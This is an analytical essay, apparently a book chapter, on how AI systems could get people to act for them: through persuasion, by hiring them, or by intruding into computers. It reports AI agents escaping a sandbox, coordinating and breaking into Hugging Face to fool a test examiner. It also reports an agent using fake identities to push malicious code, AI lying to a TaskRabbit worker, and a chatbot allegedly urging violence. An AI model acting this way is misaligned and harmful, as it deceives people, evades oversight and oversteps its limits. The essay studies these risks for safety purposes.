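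A model told to focus on facts and evidence was 27 per cent more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

Gains in persuasion tended to come with lower accuracy. Automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. But the more persuasive version of GPT-4o made a higher proportion of false claims than the older one, and the instruction to use facts reduced its accuracy further, to 62 per cent, against 78 per cent under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, almost 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

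Lying doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of saying so much. Listeners were poor at detecting the errors, however. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

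These results support the view that the danger, where there is one, comes from the software. Changes to the model's training and instructions made it much more persuasive, while the chat window and the kind of listener stayed the same. The results also suggest that the danger is harder to contain than it would be if only the largest models could persuade well. A government could watch the handful of companies that build those models, but it can't watch every laptop that can run a smaller one.

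### From an opinion to a crime

Moving a person 13 points on a question of UK policy does not show that a model could persuade them to rent a warehouse under a false name. The donors could lose at most a pound, which the researchers had just given them, and they were helping a well-known charity. Nobody in these experiments had to keep a secret, break a law or do anything later. The researchers also chose the goal and told the models what kind of argument to use, so the experiments measured the models' ability to persuade, not their inclination to do so.

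People don't automatically act on their opinions, even in mild ways. Earlier work by the same group, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that conversations packed with information were very good at changing attitudes but less effective at getting people to take political action. An AI looking for accomplices might need techniques that no trial of this kind has compared.

The effects also faded. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion after a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In September 2026, the team followed up with participants in the later experiments, though they had not registered this follow-up in advance. Among people who had discussed policy, typically ten months before, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donors received another pound about four and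 a half months after their conversation, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers measurably affected how much of it they gave away. An AI that needed someone's help for a year would therefore have to keep persuading them, which it could easily do.

Outside an experiment, a persuasive AI would also have to compete with other sources of advice. The participants heard one side from one partner, and they were paid for a conversation that most people would probably not sit through in their spare time. Someone considering a dangerous favour can ask a friend, a colleague or a different chatbot, and their advice may matter more than any weakness in the original argument.

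But averages can also make the danger look smaller than it is. An AI seeking help might need to persuade only a few unusual people. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. If one in a million of them would do something reckless for a chatbot, there would be hundreds of such people, but an experiment with 7,000 participants would almost certainly include none of them.

For some purposes, an AI would only need to change someone's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system could influence its auditors. An auditor who wrongly comes to believe that a system is safe can approve it without breaking any law or feeling any guilt. The trials are more relevant to this case than to the recruitment of criminals, though auditors have colleagues, test results and a professional reason to be suspicious, which the participants did not.

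### Supporters of GPT-4o

OpenAI turned off GPT-4o partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less. Large numbers of users demanded GPT-4o back, which surprised some OpenAI researchers. This account comes from *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, whose advocates believe that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic. It gives no figures for the protests. The page argues that if reflexive flattery could win this much loyalty, a clever system that was trying to win it could win a great deal more.

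Perhaps it could, but the protesters were asking a company to keep selling something they liked, which is legal and takes little effort. Their protest can be explained without supposing that GPT-4o had any plan to survive. The episode is more relevant to whether people can switch off an AI. A company that controls every computer running a model may still find it awkward to shut the model down because its customers object. These customers were attached to that particular software, since they did not want the available replacement.

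The same page mentions a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. They only had to believe that there was a parade, which is not a controversial claim.

### The lawsuit over Gemini

The errands described in a lawsuit against Google were much more dangerous. Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent, Alphabet, on 4 March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son Jonathan, according to *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026). The father's lawyers support the allegations with quotations from the chat logs. As of April 2026, Google had not filed an answer in court, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*.

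Jonathan Gavalas began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He was going through a divorce and faced a charge of domestic battery, to which he had pleaded not guilty. Lawyers in a wrongful death suit against Google allege that within weeks he believed Gemini was conscious and was his wife. Gemini allegedly gave him missions, with real addresses, to obtain a robot body for it, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*.

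According to O'Brien's (2026) account of a lawsuit, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, a 36-year-old man drove to a place near Miami's airport on 29 September with knives and tactical gear. He was looking for a humanoid robot and planned to intercept a truck. The lawyers allege that Gemini had told him to destroy the truck and the witnesses. The truck never appeared, and he went home. He killed himself on 2 October, and the lawyers allege that Gemini had encouraged him to.

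Google says it designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that the chatbot told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It also acknowledges that its models are not perfect. A spokesperson told Chow that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role play. The lawyers respond that when Gavalas once asked Gemini whether they were role-playing, it told him they were not. They also allege that his messages set off 38 internal flags for sensitive content, but Google never restricted his account. In the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, they blame Google's design, accusing the company of building Gemini to "never break character" and to keep users engaged through emotional dependence.

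If the allegations are true, the software supplied the story, the targets and the encouragement, while a man with a car and some knives was to do the physical work. The robot mattered only as part of the story. Nothing in these reports suggests that Gemini was carrying out a real plan to acquire a body, and a system with such a plan would probably not have sent its only helper to wait for a truck that never came. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI systems seek bodies, but if a court accepts the allegations, it is better evidence that a person may risk his life and other people's because of what a chatbot writes.

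Gavalas had also talked to the chatbot for about six weeks, compared with 14 minutes in the experiments, and had come to regard it as someone he loved. The lawyers allege that Gemini told him to cut off contact with his father, calling his father a foreign asset. That would have removed one of the people most likely to talk him out of it. But he was one man in a very bad period of his life, and a lawsuit can't show how many other users received similar messages and ignored them.

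### Why refusal is a safeguard

As long as robots fall short of human dexterity, an AI that had escaped its owners' control would have to rely on people for much of its physical work. It might send commands to machines already running, but people would still have to unpack the servers, connect the cables and handle the flasks. Persuasion is therefore more valuable to such a system than it would be if capable robots were common. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list persuasion, deception and programming among the abilities that AI could learn by imitating people or develop through reinforcement learning. They consider such abilities dangerous when a system has them at a superhuman level and acts on its own goals.

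Dependence on people is also a weakness, because people can refuse, warn the police, do the job badly, or agree and later regret it. Suppose an AI openly asked 100,000 people to help with an obvious crime, and one in 10,000 agreed while one in 100 reported it. It would gain ten helpers and a thousand reports. A system that had to stay hidden could not ask so widely, and would have to guess in advance who was likely to agree.

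If Anyone Builds It disputes how much protection this gives. The page suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. It would then have far fewer people to persuade, but people who are willing to obey a chatbot and also have the training and access are much rarer than people who are merely willing. The page also argues that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a sufficiently clever AI could take charge of robot bodies if it needed them. If so, human refusal would protect people less as robots spread, because robots could replace people who might have refused.

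A more immediate problem is that people can refuse only what they understand. The caretaker who turns off a boiler because he believes an inspector wants it off doesn't know there is anything to refuse. An AI could divide a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and give each one to a different person. Participants in the 2026 trials were so bad at noticing false claims that relying on the caretaker's suspicions would be unwise. A rule that he must call the inspector's office on its published number would work better, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the message is. The rule would be less useful against an AI with money, which could offer people ordinary work at the going rate without having to convince them of anything.

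## Paid help: shops run by AI and agents that hire people

An AI system with money can hire people without having to win them over. A plumber who gets a clear request and a deposit will usually turn up without asking much about the customer. Since 2025, a San Francisco start-up called Andon Labs has been testing how far AI agents can get this way by giving them real money and putting them in charge of small businesses where people do the physical work.

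### A refrigerator in the lunchroom

The earliest of these businesses was in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. For about a month in 2025, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, named Claudius, ran the shop. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero. They also said that it was a digital agent and that Andon Labs' staff would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee, so Claudius bought labour as well as stock.

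Claudius decided what to sell, what to charge and when to reorder. It dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, through the office's messaging system. People carried the goods and filled the refrigerator. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The month-long trial was a fair test of whether a model could manage a shop, but not of whether strangers would do business with it.

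Claudius managed the shop badly and lost money. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for dangerous items. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Its steepest loss came after one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts. When somebody pointed out that nearly all of them qualified for its employee discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but it resumed offering them within days.

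On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find other people to do the restocking. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. The threat is the more relevant part here because a customer who can pay doesn't depend on any particular worker, although in this case Claudius had nobody else to hire.

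### More agents, smaller losses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools. It could look up its customers' past orders, browse suppliers' websites, and always see what it had paid for each item. An AI agent called Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, and another, Clothius, designed T-shirts and stress balls. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

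The business largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money, though the sums were small. In one message, Cash congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75 and put the total so far at $2,649.20, against a quarterly target of $15,000, but miscalculated the amount remaining by about $64. Anthropic gives much of the credit for the improvement to making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Cash may even have been a hindrance. It cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency towards customers for every one it refused. The two agents also spent some nights writing to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence".

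Claudius could choose a supplier but couldn't pay one, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested the system in their newsroom talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

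When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It dropped the idea when a colleague said it had no authority to employ anyone. Nobody had told Claudius to hire a guard; it tried to because the problem needed someone on site. The attempt was inept, but it is evidence that an AI system can decide to hire people even when hiring isn't its task.

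### A shop that hired its own clerks

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, under an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna could therefore spend money without asking, which Claudius could not. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* and News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describe a division of work roughly like this:

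| Task | Luna's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Planned the look of the shop, chose a muralist, ordered an alarm system | Andon Labs signed the lease; tradespeople did the work |
| Stock | Chose and ordered goods, set prices | Clerks handled the goods |
| Hiring | Advertised, held about 20 interviews, chose the staff | Andon Labs became the legal employer and guaranteed the pay |
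| Sales | Took orders by telephone and processed payment | Clerks told customers to pick up the telephone |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Andon Labs prompted the decision, reviewed it and carried it out |

Luna advertised on Indeed, an ordinary job site, so it didn't need a special marketplace for AI employers. It interviewed applicants in video calls of 5 to 15 minutes, with its camera off, and offered some of them work after a single call. It didn't always mention that it was an AI, and explained that doing so would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

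Many of Luna's mistakes involved things that would be obvious to anyone standing in the shop. It bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It chose a painter for the shopfront who turned out to be in Afghanistan. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna also failed to arrange staff for the opening weekend, then contacted its new employees until one agreed to come in.

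Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left, and the AI had cost about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). If the takings went back into the budget, the shop has spent about $60,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI would account for nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for stock and two clerks' wages. Andon Labs must therefore be paying some of the bills separately, so the true loss is probably larger than these figures show.

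The shop made the news again in August, when Luna dismissed a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but the handbook "disappeared" from its memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna let the lateness continue until Andon Labs told it to look for its own rules and consider whether the clerk was still suitable. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) says it feels as though people led Luna to the decision, and he sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The remark about marketing seems a little harsh, since the company has published plenty of embarrassing details. But he is right about the decision, and headlines about an AI firing a human leave out Andon Labs' prompting.

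The clerks don't always do what Luna tells them. The one it dismissed had asked to buy snacks with the company card, and bought them even after Luna withdrew its approval. Another told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that he sometimes ignores requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking the cover of an electrical socket in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He described the job as almost running the store himself alongside an AI with a checklist.

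Andon Labs has also made the clerks oddly dependent on Luna. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The clerk had the mugs in front of him, but nobody had authorised him to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

### A café without pastries

The company's café in Stockholm is a second case of an AI hiring staff. Its manager is an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini when the café opened in April. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed by telephone and made offers without human help. Mona also arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for serving food and for outdoor seating, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). Luna, by contrast, needed human help with its permits.

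By May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink. Less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on setting up. Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden.

The newest account, Kenh14's Vietnamese news article *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* from November 2026, gives a different opening date from AP's and needs some caution. It reports that the café was still not profitable, even though Mona had moved to a newer OpenAI model. In the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food because some pastries had gone unsold and been thrown away. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball. Waste fell, but customers who asked for food at lunchtime found none and left. A barista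 could see the problem but didn't get to decide what the café ordered.

Andon Labs now wants other companies to run such experiments. In September it announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, a telephone, banking and a browser so that they can run any organisation. Pion was then a research preview with a waiting list, which shows only that people are interested. The shop and the café are still the better evidence that an agent can get paid work done, because people there worked for months under an AI's direction and received wages.

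### GPT-4 and the visual puzzle

A much older story about an AI hiring someone is better known than any of these. In the version that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television and in the *New York Times*, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a captcha, a distorted picture that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 couldn't solve it, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said that it wasn't and that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

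Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* calls this version wildly misleading, on the basis of transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves these puzzles. They told it that it already had a TaskRabbit account, gave it a credit card and told it to use the name Mary Brown. They also dealt with TaskRabbit on its behalf. When GPT-4 lost track of the task partway through, they nudged it by supplying a line of reasoning, to the effect that it couldn't solve captchas but the worker could. (The magazine had to correct its own account of how people guided the model, on 14 April 2026.)

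Harari's version closely follows the one in GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's training and safety tests. The system card left out the prompts and the interventions. An article in Quanta Magazine suggests that companies may like such stories because they make the product seem powerful.

The objection is right about the plan, since people decided that GPT-4 should hire somebody, chose where, and supplied the identity and the money. Claudius showed more initiative in its clumsy offer to its would-be guard. The objection is weaker on the lie, which the article explains as a statistically likely excuse because the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor eyesight. That may well be how the sentence came about, but an excuse that is likely because people find it believable also works well for deceiving somebody. The false name matters more, because researchers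 had told GPT-4 to pose as a woman called Mary Brown, and it could hardly admit to being a robot without abandoning the part.

Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations are better evidence that agents will lie for money. AP reports that an agent in the simulations promised customers refunds it never paid, and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal. People often haggle this way too, but no researcher had to give the agent a false identity to get it to lie.

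The article's author also hired a worker on TaskRabbit to get past a captcha on Harari's website. Before going on, he phoned her and said with a laugh that he was just checking she wasn't an AI. But Luna talks to customers by phone every day, so a voice on the phone is now weak evidence that the speaker is human. Asking directly might still work with an agent as candid as Luna was about its face.

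### What limits a paying AI

If Anyone Builds It lists payment among the ways an AI could get outside help, and the page compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The shops support the first half of this. An agent with a card and an email address found people to stand behind a counter, paint a wall and fit an alarm, and it needed neither a robot nor a stolen password. Removing any one worker would not have stopped it, because Luna soon recommended a replacement for the clerk it dismissed. (It chose badly. The candidate had missed the first appointment for an interview.)

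The comparison with crime bosses is weaker, because a boss in prison has lieutenants who fear him or owe him something, and who can tell him what is really going on. Luna can offer only wages, and it couldn't stop an employee from buying snacks. Money is enough for a job that the worker would do for anyone, but a secret or dangerous job also takes loyalty or fear, and these experiments didn't test whether an AI could command either.

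These agents also could not have supported themselves financially. The copies Karnofsky describes earn money as engineers and traders and spend the surplus on growth, while Luna's sales barely covered the cost of running Luna. But gift shops rarely make much money, and models are much better at programming than at estimating how many napkins a café needs. A misaligned agent that only wanted a few errands done might not need a profit, because it could spend its starting money, such as the $100,000 Luna received on its first day.

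Control over payment is probably the strongest safeguard, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bad plan. The agents spent money from accounts that people had opened for them, so people could have stopped the spending. But this control is inconvenient. Claudius had to ask before every purchase, and Andon Labs dropped that rule for Luna because an agent that needs permission for even small purchases can't do much managing. Other businesses will feel the same pressure to loosen control. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed by Quanta Magazine, doubts that AI systems have any will to survive, but she still thinks that one with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage, even if it was only playing a role.

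Employment law gives people another way to control an AI employer. Luna's clerks work for Andon Labs, which is answerable for what Luna does and so has a reason to watch it. Software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff, who have stepped in several times when Luna overlooked labour rules, according to etailment. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist in Stockholm, asked AP who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. At present Andon Labs presumably would be, but blame would be much less clear for an agent that nobody admitted to owning. One-off jobs are also easier to arrange than employment. Luna's muralist needed a commission and a payment, and didn't have to join anyone's staff.

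The workers' own judgement protected the shop mostly from silly instructions. A clerk can see that moving an electrical cover makes no sense, so he leaves it where it is. He would have less reason to refuse a sensible instruction that was one piece of a harmful plan, especially because people who are paid to do something are less likely to ask why a stranger wants it done. A courier, for example, rarely wonders about a parcel the way a caretaker might wonder about an inspector who wants the boiler off.

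Andon Labs' agents have so far been lenient employers. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning and was generous with days off. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's bad deals came from its training to be helpful, which made it too eager to be nice. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says that more ruthless models made more money in tests, and that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals hard. An agent that can't refuse a discount is easy to exploit but not very frightening. Training that fixes this could also make an agent less scrupulous about how it gets money, and Anthropic has warned that criminals might use a money-making agent to finance their activities. An agent without an owner's payment card would need somebody else's account, which it might get by breaking into a computer.

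## Computer intrusion: the Hugging Face break-in and attacks on machinery

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents used other people's accounts to break into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company. In August OpenAI published a long technical report on the break-in, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's investigation, two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

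### An exam with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got into its target, and was told to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, to measure the most its models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the Internet and other agents.

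Some of the tasks probably had no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. A persistent agent with an impossible task keeps looking for a way to complete it, and one of the few things these agents could reach was an internal store of software packages that they all shared.

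On 8 July an agent worked out how to leave messages in the store for other agents. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent sent hundreds of work assignments to the others. Some looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' scores.

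| Date in July 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Set up the message board and reached the Internet | OpenAI restarted its tests after a security problem |
| 10 | Found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online | |
| 11 | Got into Hugging Face's servers and ran their own commands | |
| 12 | Spread further, until many of them stopped at once | |
| 13 | Lost their access | Hugging Face shut them out |
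| 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents and stopped the tests |

Karnofsky's scenario assumes that copies of a model would coordinate, and these copies did, without a person arranging it. But OpenAI had trained most of them to work together, and they were all trying to get past the same examiner. METR also found that their cooperation sometimes turned into conflict. Agents with different tasks and no common obstacle might have had much less reason to communicate.

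### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, according to its timeline of the attack, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI gives much the same explanation. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. They had read the ExploitGym paper, though, and concluded that an automated examiner would read their logs and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the examiner worked, so that they could fool it.

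As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such examiner. Any of the agents could have submitted the flag it had worked out and received full marks.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group. Armstrong replied to Brooks that a powerful AI would know what people meant but might not care, and these agents fit that description fairly well.

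The evidence about motive has some weaknesses. The logs were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and METR can't rule out that Sol gave a misleading account. About 7 per cent of the logs contained entries the agents had faked while practising ways to deceive the examiner. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report before publication, though METR says any important removals are marked in the text.

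### The damage and how it ended

OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator access to a connected group of machines, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. They also used an account and a rented computer belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder altered public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its passwords and keys. The known harm consisted of compromised information and the time people spent on the cleanup.

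The attack had lost most of its force before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to spot suspicious events, had flagged the intrusion, and the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only after an alert on 19 July about agents in its systems. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model, and wider pauses followed.

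Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the package store. OpenAI then blocked the route the agents had been using and replaced the store, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had a new message board and another way out. This is good evidence for the fourth premise of the argument about software, that one route can replace another.

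The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off once it knew what they were doing. Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems. It did have AI of its own, as Barak and Edelman would expect. Its investigators first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days.

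After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This supports the claim that the danger originates in the software, because OpenAI changed what guided the models' behavior. But the result comes from OpenAI itself, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. A hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent found both the working login details and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

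### The maintainer who refused

Later in July an agent in Britain tried to solve a computer security problem by deceiving a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks and ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs took a total of 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Most came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a typical agent would behave like this.

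That agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

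AISI had deliberately given the agents Internet access, switched off the models' security filters, and not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the problem within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Its staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because of unusual traffic leaving the test systems. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting real-world harm, though AISI thinks only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

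The agent moved from hacking machines to manipulating people when that looked more promising, so blocking one method can lead an AI to try another. The maintainer was also better placed to refuse than the caretaker in the boiler example, who has only the caller's word about the inspector. Maintainers routinely review strangers' code, and this one could check the code for signs of trouble, whatever the fake people said about it.

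### Practice networks

The agents in both incidents were trying to get through a test by any route they could find, so neither incident measures how capable the models are. AISI measures capability with simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain of 32 steps, in nine groups, that ends with the agent taking sensitive data from a protected database. In May 2026 AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

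The simulated networks are small and have no defenders, and the agent starts with access. A bank with security staff on duty would be much harder to rob. Hugging Face did have defenders and agents still got in, so the real incident is in some ways more worrying than the simulated one. But it took hundreds of agents working for days, and they used login details that people had left in public.

People can use the same abilities on purpose. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI tools to help with their cyber operations.

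### From computers to machinery

Software operates physical machinery through industrial control systems, which run power stations, waterworks and factories. Suppose a tank of liquid has to stay at 60 degrees. A sensor measures the temperature, and a small computer called the controller compares it with the target, or setpoint. If the liquid is too warm, the controller speeds up a cooling pump. An operator watches the temperature on a screen and can change the setpoint. An intruder who broke into this system could raise the setpoint, send the pump a false command, or show the operator a false temperature. Research published by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, models such events, in which altered outputs from a plant's controls push the plant into an abnormal state.

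A real plant has many such connections. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) draws on a test facility for reactor technology that records 11,899 data points, from which the researchers selected 214 sensors and setpoints to study. An intruder who only wants to stop a plant may not need to understand much of this, but one who wants to cause a particular kind of damage has to know which data points matter.

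Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, showed that code can break machines. People wrote it, very probably for the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it. It targeted Iran's plant at Natanz, where fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges enrich uranium. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed so that some failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that the plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant's own motors did the damage, so the attackers didn't need a machine of their own on site.

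But the attackers did need more than code. The control network at Natanz had no connection to the Internet, so somebody had to carry the program in, probably on a memory stick. The programmers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and they reportedly tested the program on centrifuges of the same type. An AI without a body could perhaps steal the plans, but it would still need a person to carry the memory stick, and without test equipment it would have to risk using an untested program.

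AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In the May results, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent.

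The shorter attack seems to be the harder one. If all the steps in a chain were equally difficult and the agent had one try at each, its chance of success at a single step would be the overall success rate to the power of one over the number of steps:

- The Last Ones: 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.98
- Cooling Tower: 0.3^(1/7) ≈ 0.84

This comparison is crude because agents can retry and a step in one range may be much bigger than a step in the other. Still, it suggests that a model's skill on office networks may not carry over fully to machinery. Cooling Tower also has the same limits as the other range, including that no one tries to stop the attack.

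### Stopping a plant and running one

Many plants keep the control network separate from the office network, so that an intruder who can read the company's email can't reach the pumps. The separation is often incomplete, because managers want live production figures and suppliers want to service their equipment remotely. OpenAI's sandbox had the same weakness. It kept the agents off the Internet but let them use the package store, through which they got out. AISI's ranges begin with the agent already inside, so they don't measure how often a model could get past such a barrier. Human attackers don't always get past it either. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, mentions pro-Russian hackers who tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden in spring 2025.

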